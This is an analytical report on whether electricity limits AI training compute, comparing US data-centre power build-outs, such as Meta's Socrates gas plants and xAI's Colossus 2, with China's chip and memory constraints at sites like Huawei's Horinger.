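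Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, has two such plants made of small machines, called Socrates South and Socrates North. According to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*, Meta applied for a permit for the southern plant in the first quarter of 2025. The state's siting board approved it on 9 June, and the pipeline company Williams began construction that month. Each plant has 15 turbines and 15 piston engines that can together produce up to 258 MW, though its official rating is 200 MW. Neither plant connects to the grid. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* reports that turbines with a capacity of about 139 MW were running at Socrates South by the end of August 2026, and forecasts that both plants will be fully working by 30 November. On that schedule, Socrates South would take 20 to 22 months to go from application to full power.

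The table below assumes that the company applies for a connection or orders its turbines on the day it buys the land, and that all the power arrives at once. The data centre then reaches full load when both the halls and the power are ready.

| Source of power | Power ready (months) | 1 GW at full load (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, most regions | 30–60 | 33–60 |
| Grid, Northern Virginia at worst | 84 | 84 |
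| Small on-site gas turbines | 18–24 | 33–37 |
| Large on-site combined-cycle plant | 36–48 | 36–48 |

With small turbines, construction of the halls sets the date. With a grid connection, power usually does.

xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, went faster than any of these rows at Colossus 2 in Memphis. It started beside an existing building, cleared land in February 2025, had 239 MW of IT power running by that October and had 946 MW by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. It put its turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts about 1.3 GW of generating capacity at the site and no grid supply, and 946 MW of computers would need about 1.3 GW with cooling and other overheads, so the two estimates agree.

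Few companies can copy xAI, because much of this capacity came from a supplier with a small fleet. Solaris Energy Infrastructure had orders for 1,700 MW of turbines in 2025, and xAI accounted for 67% of them, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*. Other developers have gone directly to the turbine makers. At least three of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme will use on-site gas plants to avoid grid queues, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

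### Why companies pay for speed

Electricity from small turbines usually costs more than grid power, but the price matters less to an AI company than to most large users. Epoch AI estimates that chips cost about ten times as much as power at the largest current data centres, so power would still cost much less than chips if its price tripled.

Newkirk and colleagues tried to measure what speed is worth. They modelled a training centre with 100,000 H100 chips and a peak load of about 131 MW at 4,317 places in the continental United States. For each place they simulated the cooling load, sunshine and battery wear hour by hour. They then looked for the cheapest design that could carry the full load in at least 99% of hours, using solar panels with batteries or a private gas plant with diesel backup, and compared these with a grid connection. Finally, they added the value of the computing lost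 while the company waits:

adjusted cost per kWh = (construction + running costs + rental value of the idle chips) ÷ electricity delivered.

The model discounts both costs and electricity at 7% a year. The rental value is the number of chips times the idle hours times $2.40, the market price of an hour on an H100. Solar with batteries takes two years to build in the model, and a gas plant takes about four because of the wait for turbines.

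The grid usually has the lowest energy cost. In an analysis that also included the cost of idle chips, solar with batteries was cheapest in 85% of places and the grid in the other 15%. If gas plants took three years instead of four, solar would be cheapest in 55% of places, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%. The cheapest solar design uses direct current throughout, which saves 18% on average by avoiding the equipment that converts solar power to alternating current and back.

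An example from Texas shows why a delay costs much more than expensive power. The best solar design costs 27 cents per kWh in the Permian Basin, and grid power in Houston costs about 5.5 cents. At a steady draw of 100 MW, the solar power would cost about $190 million a year more. Renting out 100,000 chips would bring in $2.1 billion a year, so opening one year sooner would cover the extra cost of solar power for about eleven years.

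The calculation probably overstates the loss. It counts the full rental price, but a company that times its chip orders to match its power hasn't yet paid for the chips, so it loses only the profit. Solar and the grid break even at a median price of $1.61 per chip-hour. If the profit were below $1, solar would beat the grid only in the sunniest regions. But a company racing to finish a frontier model may value a chip-hour at far more than the rental price.

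The ranking of technologies is less reliable than the finding about speed. Newkirk and colleagues assume that developers can get land without delay and buy direct-current equipment that manufacturers don't yet sell at this scale. At a typical American capacity factor, a site with a steady load of 1 GW would need more than 4 GW of solar panels, covering about twice the area of Manhattan, and it would need more panels to get through cloudy weeks. The four-year wait for gas is about twice as long as Meta needed at Socrates South. As of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned gigawatt site that would run mainly on solar, while several companies were already building with gas.

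### Epoch AI's tally for 2030

Even if a few sites get power quickly, there may not be enough for all of them. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that American AI data centres would need 30 to 80 GW by 2030, and tested whether the country could supply 100 GW. By late November 2026 the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, had about 20 GW of total facility power. Reaching 100 GW would therefore require about 80 GW more in four years.

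Epoch AI added up the gas turbine production plans of GE Vernova and Siemens and got more than 200 GW by 2030. Mitsubishi Heavy, the third large maker, plans to double its output over two years.

Those turbines will go to buyers all over the world. Most turbines that leave the factory in 2030 will start running after that year, so this estimate covers only 2026 to 2029, when the two companies plan to make about 190 GW. If American buyers get the same share of each company's turbines as they had of its revenue, they will receive about 56 GW. That is between the nearly 30 GW of new gas plants that CSIS found in government data for the period to 2030 and the 70 GW or more that, according to CSIS, is possible based on a wider survey by S&P. Grid planners would count on about 80% of the 56 GW, or 45 GW.

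Utilities also want turbines for factories, homes and replacements for old coal plants. GE Vernova told investors in 2025 that only a small part of its backlog was for data centres, while AI accounted for about 65% of Siemens' most recent orders. If data centres got half of the turbines, they would have about 22 GW. Rich AI companies could outbid other customers for more, but they are less likely to be able to expand production in time, because the wait for a new turbine is four to seven years, depending on the model, according to Newkirk and colleagues.

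American developers installed about 40 GW of solar in 2024. Epoch AI assumed they would install the same amount each year for five years, for a total of 200 GW, then divided by five to allow for nights and bad weather. That leaves an average output of 40 GW.

The building rate has held up so far. Developers completed about 40 GW of solar in 2025, including rooftops, and planned more for 2026. Dividing by five is more doubtful. It roughly matches the average output of American panels over a year, so it works only if batteries or gas plants can supply power when the panels produce too little. PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts on 13% of a solar farm's nameplate capacity at peak times, which would reduce the 200 GW to 26 GW. Other customers will also use much of that power. If data centres got half of the 26 to 40 GW, they would have 13 to 20 GW.

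**Flexible load.** Utilities build enough plants for the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year, and much of that capacity stands idle the rest of the time. A data centre that cuts its use in those few peak hours can connect without a new power plant. Researchers at Duke University estimated that the American grid could take 76 GW of new load if the new customers cut 0.25% of their yearly use, and 126 GW if they cut 1%.

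A 0.25% cut in annual power use equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, though in practice a site would reduce its load by about a quarter for about 85 hours. At $2.40 an hour, 22 idle hours cost about $53 per H100 each year, while opening a month late costs about $1,750. If accepting the cuts let a company open a month sooner, the gain would cover more than thirty years of them.

Companies have nevertheless been slow to agree to power cuts. Google has agreed to cuts in Indiana and Tennessee, EPRI is running trials, and a start-up called Emerald AI is working with Oracle and Nvidia on the software. PJM proposed to let data centres avoid some charges if they accepted cuts in emergencies, and to force cuts on them if too few volunteered. Data centre companies objected that the plan singled them out for inferior service while exempting existing customers, and utilities said PJM had no authority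 to create what amounted to a new class of retail service. As Epoch AI points out, these objections were mainly to the plan's terms, so a different plan might succeed.

Training runs can probably cope with cuts in power, since operators already have to stop and restart them when chips fail. But the 76 GW is best read as an upper limit, because nobody has tried flexible load on anything close to that scale, and spare generating capacity doesn't help a site whose local line or transformer is already full.

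| Source | Epoch AI's figure, to 2030 | Rough amount for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines (GE Vernova, Siemens) | over 200 GW worldwide | about 22 GW |
| Solar | 200 GW nameplate, 40 GW usable | 13–20 GW |
| Flexible load | 76–126 GW | no more than 76 GW |

New gas and solar plants would thus supply 35 to 42 GW if data centres get half of what the country builds. That would be enough for growth from 20 GW to 55 GW, the middle of Epoch AI's range for 2030. Reaching 100 GW would take another 38 to 45 GW from flexible load, smaller turbine makers and coal plants that stay open longer than planned. That is possible, but unless the last two sources contribute a lot, it would take more than half of the flexible load in the Duke estimate. Epoch AI's conclusion that power will probably not stop American AI growth before 2030 therefore looks sound for its central forecast but less certain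 for 100 GW.

### The case that electricity is the limit

CSIS came to the opposite conclusion in 2025 and called electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. American nameplate capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2024, but wind and solar replaced coal plants that grid planners could count on. Using PJM's ratings for each type of plant, CSIS estimated that total firm capacity had stagnated and perhaps fallen.

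Flat demand hid the problem until data centres began to grow. CSIS concluded that the United States now has effectively no spare capacity, so every new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of firm supply in the same region. New plants can serve new customers only after making up for old ones that close. CSIS cited shortages in California in 2020, Texas in 2021 and the Southeast in 2022, along with warnings from the national reliability organisation, NERC, and from PJM and its Midwestern neighbour, MISO, that reserve margins are shrinking. CSIS expected a gas plant with equipment ordered in 2025 to open in 2030 or later.

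CSIS also wrote that the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in an interview in late 2025 that he had chips in stock that he couldn't plug in because he was short of power and of finished buildings near it. These unused chips are a strong sign that power is the binding constraint. Microsoft has also spread its Fairwater data centres over several regions to get enough power, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

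OpenAI paid for the CSIS paper and would benefit from the faster permits and federal support that the paper recommends. Nadella had no such obvious motive for his remark, since he was telling investors that Microsoft was struggling to use what it had bought. But he was describing one company at one time, and a shortage of finished buildings near a power supply can end within a year or two as new ones open.

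CSIS and Epoch AI agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about spare grid capacity. The grid has little to spare at peak times, as CSIS says, but Epoch AI is also right that it has plenty at most other times, so the size of the shortage depends on how many data centres will accept power cuts at peak times. The two also disagree about how much power companies can supply without the grid. CSIS recommended that the government make it easier to build private power systems for data centres, but it wrote before xAI had shown that a company could run a gigawatt site that way. Waits for turbines are now the better reason to expect a shortage, because they delay both grid and private power.

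Opposition from residents and councils can block a site that has both power and funding. According to Epoch AI, Lordstown, Ohio, where one of the Stargate sites is under construction, has banned future data centres, and the Stargate site in Michigan has also met resistance. One cause of opposition is the cost of electricity. A report for the Virginia legislature, which Newkirk and colleagues cite, found that new infrastructure for data centres could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill.

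On-site plants avoid the grid, but they bring turbines close to people's homes. So far, the known cases of opposition have mostly affected later projects. Lordstown's ban, for example, applies to future data centres, not the one the Stargate partners are building. Developers have also moved to states that want data centres. Louisiana and Mississippi had almost none before companies chose them for multi-gigawatt projects. Opposition will delay training compute more if it spreads to those states.

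### Projected and actual opening dates

In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that five American sites would each pass 1 GW of total facility power between January and July 2026. Its current estimates are for IT power, so the table converts between the two using Epoch AI's default ratios, 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for SpaceXAI and Oracle. It gives a range for Microsoft and Meta because either ratio could apply to them.

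| Site | Projected to pass 1 GW | IT power, late November 2026 (MW) | Total facility power (MW) | Passed 1 GW of facility power | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 1,037 | 1,244 | March 2026 | 2 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 1,246 | 1,744 | June 2026 | 4 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 636 | 763–890 | not yet | at least 8 |
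| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 676 | 811–946 | expected January–July 2027 | 8–14 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | 824 | 1,154 | November 2026 | 4 |

Three of the five sites had passed 1 GW of facility power by November 2026, a little over three months late on average. Only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had passed 1 GW of IT power. Colossus 2 overtook New Carlisle during November and is now the largest site by power as well as by computing capacity.

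The best evidence that power has delayed an American data centre comes from Meta's Prometheus. By the end of August Meta had finished the tents for its newest computers, but the northern ones had no electricity because their gas plants weren't yet running. Meta had aimed to open the first two plants in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expected them to be complete by the end of November, so the lack of power delayed those tents by a few months. Six more tents will probably have to wait for a third plant, which isn't due until the third quarter of 2028.

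At Abilene, by contrast, the large substation looked complete in late July while workers were still fitting out four of the eight buildings. At New Carlisle, five buildings waited for generators that looked unfinished in February, but these were only for backup. Fairwater Atlanta may never reach 1 GW, because Epoch AI expects no further growth there. Epoch AI had called the site's projection borderline, so the shortfall is more likely due to an overestimate than to a long delay.

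These dates are approximate because Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, and satellite images of a site can be months apart. Colossus 2, for example, passed 1 GW sometime between April and June. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A two-month delay is therefore within the margin of error, but an eight-month delay is probably real.

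The five sites also give too favourable a picture of the country, because Epoch AI tracks a planned data centre only after construction has begun, and only if it has a good chance of being completed. Projects that never got a connection or a permit don't appear. The delays show how late a site opens once its developer has found a way to power it, but not how long the developer spent looking. Epoch AI's claim that power problems add months, not years, holds for sites that have reached that stage.

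Delays may grow as sites get bigger. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027. Epoch AI now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028, about eight months later. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana was still under construction on 27 November 2026, and Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that it will reach its full 2,064 MW of IT power in the last quarter of 2029. CSIS reports that the site will have two combined-cycle gas plants, which take longer to build than small turbines like those at Prometheus.

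## Can China turn its electricity into training compute?

Chinese companies mostly have enough electricity but too few AI chips, whereas Microsoft had chips in late 2025 that it couldn't plug in. China added power plants worth about 117 GW of steady output in 2025, nine times as much as the United States added. But the American government restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, and Chinese factories can't make enough to replace them. In September 2026, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shelved its plans to sell them abroad because Chinese demand exceeded its supply (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026).

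### What holds back Chinese chips

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips with a combined computing capacity of about 880,000 H100e, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million with about 23 million H100e. Huawei's computing output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the edges of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Other companies also make AI chips in both countries. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI computing output, which would put the Chinese total near 1.1 million H100e.

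Each AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with memory that supplies the data. The memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies. Without fast memory, the logic die sits idle until data arrives. China has trouble making both the logic dies and the memory.

Chipmakers print logic dies with lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's dies, uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the Taiwanese company TSMC will fit 224 million into Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's transistor density to stay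 about twice SMIC's through 2030. Fewer than half of SMIC's dies reportedly worked in 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*).

For now, however, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei more than lithography does. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, calculated that SMIC could make dies for tens of millions of Huawei's Ascend chips a year if it made nothing else, but that Huawei lacked the memory for them. Huawei had been relying on a stockpile. The American government announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to China that month, out of roughly 13 million that China acquired in all. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates this year's production from the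 memory available for each kind of chip.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Patel and his co-authors predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Huawei will probably beat that, mainly by putting slower memory in half of its chips. One chip with the slower memory is the 950PR, which Huawei designed for prefill, the stage when a model reads a user's prompt. Prefill needs less memory speed than other work. The 950PR makes up more than 40% of Huawei's 880,000 H100e, so a large part of this year's output is poorly suited to training.

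Huawei's chip designs are also behind Nvidia's. The 950 does half as much 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's four-year-old H100, and less than Huawei's 910C. Many 910Cs contained logic dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through a front company, in breach of export controls. The 950 has to rely much more on SMIC, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei made its dies smaller so that more of them would work. McGuire similarly suggests in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, that SMIC may be struggling to make powerful chips in large numbers. Nvidia's B300 does almost seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

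Software reduces the useful output further. Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, are newer and less reliable than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In DeepSeek's tests, a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, compared with 76% on paper, so H100e figures overstate the performance of Huawei's chips.

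Software is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, because Chinese developers are short of compute and so have good reason to improve CANN. In one sign of progress, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as open to question.

### The outlook to 2031

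With the stockpile gone, Huawei's output depends mostly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. CXMT devoted 5,000 silicon wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects this to rise to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

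The 2028 figure is hardly more than Huawei makes now because it leaves out smuggled HBM and the slower memory that Huawei puts in half of this year's chips. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 1/200 of Nvidia's instead of 1/25.

Memory becomes less of a limit over time. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, but Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 to 9 times. Huawei could add more logic to each chip to make better use of its memory, but it might then run short of wafers from SMIC.

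In a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that all Chinese memory makers together start 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, or 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. The estimate is rough because Epoch AI had to assume the performance and memory of a chip that Huawei has not described. This is the only one of Epoch AI's cases in which Chinese factories alone supply Huawei with enough chips for a very large expansion.

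After 2030, Huawei plans to rely on LogicFolding, its technique for stacking logic dies vertically to fit more transistors into the same area. It aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, three or four generations beyond what SMIC can print. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are much easier to stack because they are small. At a defect rate that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies working, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Even if bonding never failed, about half of two-die phone stacks would work, compared with only about 1% of two-die stacks for large AI chips. Huawei expects to first use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030, while Nvidia will probably stack denser dies in 2028.

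McGuire reached much the same conclusion from more generous assumptions. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, it would produce 4% and then 2% of Nvidia's computing power. The two analyses aren't fully independent, because both use the companies' published plans, which can change. Huawei presented a faster schedule in September 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), but moving the schedule forward by a few quarters wouldn't close a 25-fold gap.

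### Horinger and its empty racks

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the effect of these limits at a single site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at 81,000 H100e, with 170 MW of IT power. Epoch AI inferred from Huawei's chip sales that the racks probably held about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). The true capacity could be from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The central estimate is 7% of the 1,112,000 H100e at Colossus 2, and even the top of the range is only about an eighth.

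Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is another Huawei site in the eastern city of Wuhu. The other is at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, where the data centre company VNET has about 123,000 H100e on 221 MW, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).

China's advantage in building power plants did not make the Horinger data centre any faster to build than American ones. Its first AI building was working 20 months after land clearing began in October 2023, compared with 16 months for the first halls at New Carlisle and Abilene. The site reached 170 MW in August 2026, after 34 months, while Colossus 2 reached 946 MW in 16. On average, Horinger's buildings have taken about two years from the start of the shell to operation at nearly full capacity.

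Slow builders are an unlikely explanation, because other Chinese data centres have gone up much faster:

- At Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab, the first 120 MW took less than a year and cost a fifth of what it would in the United States, according to Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), in *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, who toured it in September.
- China Mobile finished an expansion in Hohhot, the city that Horinger belongs to, in 211 days, according to China Daily's *Modular builds back AI infrastructure* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper.
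- VNET's first buildings took roughly a year each from land clearing to operation, but those in the western part of the same campus are taking about two.

The timing at Horinger also suggests that Huawei was in no hurry to finish its halls. One building was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but didn't start operating until May 2026. Workers could surely have installed the towers in less than 15 months if the chips had been ready.

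Many racks in Chinese data centres are still empty. Cottier and Bye estimate that the four finished AI buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW of computers. Epoch AI's directory counts only 216 MW, because about 76% of racks in the surrounding district are in use. An official from a state standards institute said in 李 (2026), *华为部署全球首个3D数据中心*, that the national average is about 58% and that some AI centres are below 30%.

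Some evidence points to causes other than a chip shortage alone. Horinger had used only 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the spring, so Huawei could have filled it sooner by giving other customers less. The shortage may therefore have delayed Horinger because Huawei chose to supply others first. Zhou Yuefeng, who runs Huawei's cloud business, said in September that halls are often out of date by the time they open because chips change so fast, though he was promoting a new building design that takes nine months instead of the usual 18 to 24. Racks can also be empty because there are too few customers, and a late grid connection might have delayed Horinger without showing up in satellite images. Chip supply is still the most likely cause, since Huawei has more orders than it can fill and there is no sign that Inner Mongolia lacks builders. When Tan and her colleagues visited the zone around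 Galaxy, nearly 30,000 construction workers were on site at 22 data centre projects.

### How far power can replace efficiency

Huawei's chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. The last column below shows Epoch AI's estimates of IT power divided by computing capacity.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Capacity (H100e) | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |
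| Ulanqab (VNET) | 221 | 123,000 | 1.80 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |

The Chinese sites need 2.1 to 2.5 times as much power per H100e as Colossus 2 does in Epoch AI's figures. The gap is similar for the hardware alone. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 910Cs, uses 2.3 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's rack of GB200 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

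Huawei's newer chips may need more power per H100e. The next building at Horinger will probably use the 950DT, and Epoch AI projects that it will add 37,000 H100e and 135 MW, or about 3.6 kW per H100e. The 950DT has faster memory but slower arithmetic than the 910C, so it may do better than this ratio would imply at running models, where memory speed often matters more.

At Horinger's rate, Huawei's entire 2026 output would need about 1.8 GW of IT power. If the 950s need 3.6 kW per H100e, it would need about 2.7 GW. Cooling and other overheads raise these figures to between 2.4 and 3.5 GW. That is well under 1% of the 543 GW of nameplate capacity China added in 2025, and 2 to 3% of the steady output those plants could supply.

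Even a tenth of that steady output would run more than 4 million H100e at Horinger's efficiency, almost five times what Huawei will make this year. If the scarcest input sets the total, building twice as many power plants would add nothing to Chinese computing capacity in 2026.

The extra electricity is also cheap compared with the chips. An H100e at Horinger draws about 1.25 kW more than one at Colossus 2. At 5.5 cents per kWh, the price of grid power in Houston, that costs about $800 a year with cooling included. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT will sell for around $20,000, which is about $40,000 per H100e. A Chinese developer could therefore pay American prices for electricity with little effect on its total costs. China's grid can supply AI developers with plenty of power quickly, but that becomes valuable only if they get many more chips.

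### Legal imports

China could get more chips most quickly by buying them. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 to China. The H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100 and has faster memory. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. He was arguing for keeping the export controls, but his estimate is if anything cautious, because he used a high forecast for Chinese production.

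Three million H200s would equal about 3 million H100e, more than three times Huawei's output this year. If each needs about 1.4 kW of IT power, including its share of servers and networking, they would draw about 4 GW. A Chinese company that received a quarter of them could put 750,000 H100e in one place, about two thirds of Colossus 2's present capacity. McGuire expected such a site to be three times as powerful as the world's largest, and the difference shows how fast American sites have grown in a year.

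China has received only a small fraction of that number:

- In January 2026 the American government began to review applications to export H200s one by one.
- By July it had licensed more Chinese buyers, but deliveries were still negligible, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.
- In August the Chinese government let in the first chips, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
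- In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips and related products to China.
- On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping them.

At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, the October quarter's sales would be 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, about a tenth of Huawei's output for the year. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. She had replaced Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales and resigned the week before. The US government had also issued new export rules on 16 November, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

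Both governments can therefore block this route, and each has done so. McGuire thinks China's earlier refusal to import a weaker Nvidia chip was a negotiating tactic. China may also want to protect demand for Huawei's chips. Forecasters should treat large legal imports as possible in any given year, but one decision in Washington or Beijing could change the outlook within months.

### Smuggling and more Chinese memory

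Smugglers can bring in finished chips or the parts to make them. Blablová and Rahman thought that tens of thousands of powerful Nvidia chips had probably reached China illegally by mid-2025. Smuggled parts have mattered more. TSMC made more than 2.9 million dies for Huawei despite the controls, according to Patel and his co-authors, and those dies were the main reason Huawei could make as many chips as it did in 2024 and 2025.

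Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, it would make the equivalent of about 11 million H100s, still only 11% of Nvidia's output. The memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price, and Epoch AI calls that much smuggling implausible. Epoch AI also estimates that the HBM actually smuggled in 2026 is enough for about 80,000 chips, but this figure is speculative because it is based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

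Expanding Chinese memory production is a more likely route to millions of H100e, but it takes longer. The table compares the power that each case would need. The lower figures for 2028 and 2030 assume that Chinese chips become as efficient as those at Colossus 2 are now, and the higher figures assume that they stay as efficient as those at Horinger.

| Case | New capacity in the year (H100e) | IT power needed (GW) |
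|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 0.88 million | 1.8–2.7 |
| Three million H200s | 3 million | about 4 |
| Chinese HBM and ten times as much smuggled HBM, 2028 | 11 million | 9–23 |
| Optimistic growth in Chinese HBM, 2030 | 12–18 million | 10–38 |

The last two cases would require connecting 10 to 38 GW of new computers in a year. A country that built at the American rate could struggle to do that, since American companies added plants worth about 13 GW of steady output in 2025 for all users. China's generation grew by 56 GW that year. With cooling included, the top of the 2030 range would take most of another year's growth like that, so fast construction of plants and lines would be a real advantage for the first time. But reaching that level requires the optimistic memory case, and Epoch AI's baseline for 2028, about 1 million H100e, would need only 1 to 2 GW.

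### The Chinese case

Chinese companies and officials dispute that weaker chips will prevent China from turning its electricity into training compute. Their best technical argument is that many weak chips can do the work of a few strong ones if the connections between them are good enough. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's 72-chip rack and does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic in total. SemiAnalysis judged that the larger number of chips more than made up for the weakness of each one, and that Huawei's system was arguably a generation ahead of Nvidia's. Using more chips also takes more power, which China can supply.

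Huawei plans to link 8,192 chips in its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due by the end of 2026, and 15,488 in a successor in 2027. These counts aren't directly comparable with the 72 chips in Nvidia's rack, where every chip can communicate with every other at full speed. In the SuperPoD, neighbouring chips have fast links, but data for a distant chip has to pass through shared connections that may be congested. Epoch AI says that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well this works. The design should suit models that split their work among many specialised parts, called experts, because developers can spread the experts over many chips.

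Larger systems make better use of Huawei's chips, which could narrow the practical gap between the 81,000 H100e at Horinger and the same amount of Nvidia compute. But they don't increase the number of chips. A SuperPoD contains about 4,100 H100e, and McGuire estimates that Huawei could build at most about 600 by 2027, even with very generous assumptions about its chip production. Nvidia would build almost 300,000 comparable racks over the same period.

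China has also built a large cluster without any foreign chips, according to its state media. The Sugon 8000, in Zhengzhou, links 100,000 accelerators and had been running for more than a month by late August. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, calls it the first fully Chinese cluster of that size. If each accelerator matched a 910C, the cluster would have about 76,000 H100e, which is slightly less than Horinger and about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

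The article argues that electricity may decide the race, because each country is limited by its scarcest input and in the United States that is power. This reasoning is sound, but it applies to China too, where the scarcest input is chips. The article also quotes an official projection that Chinese computing centres will use about 800 TWh in 2030, up from 170 TWh in 2025 and far above the 289 to 479 TWh in outside forecasts. If AI chips accounted for all of the increase, at Horinger's efficiency, China would need about 26 million more H100e by 2030. Huawei could make that many only in something like Epoch AI's optimistic case, so the projection probably includes many ordinary servers or overstates what China will build.

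Chinese developers' plans run into the same shortage. Epoch AI projects that VNET's campus at Ulanqab will grow to 388,000 H100e on 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027, about a fifth of what it expects at Colossus 2 by then. It assumes the campus will use Huawei's 910Cs, and the expansion would need about 350,000 more of them. That is four fifths of all the 910Cs Huawei is expected to make in 2026, after which the stockpiled memory for them runs out. VNET will therefore probably need newer chips or more time.

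DeepSeek's plans are larger still. It is preparing a big order of Huawei chips for a site of about 1 GW, also at Ulanqab, that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The report relies on unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. The planned chip is the 950DT, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Its fast memory is useful for both training and running models, so the choice of chip does not show which DeepSeek intends to do.

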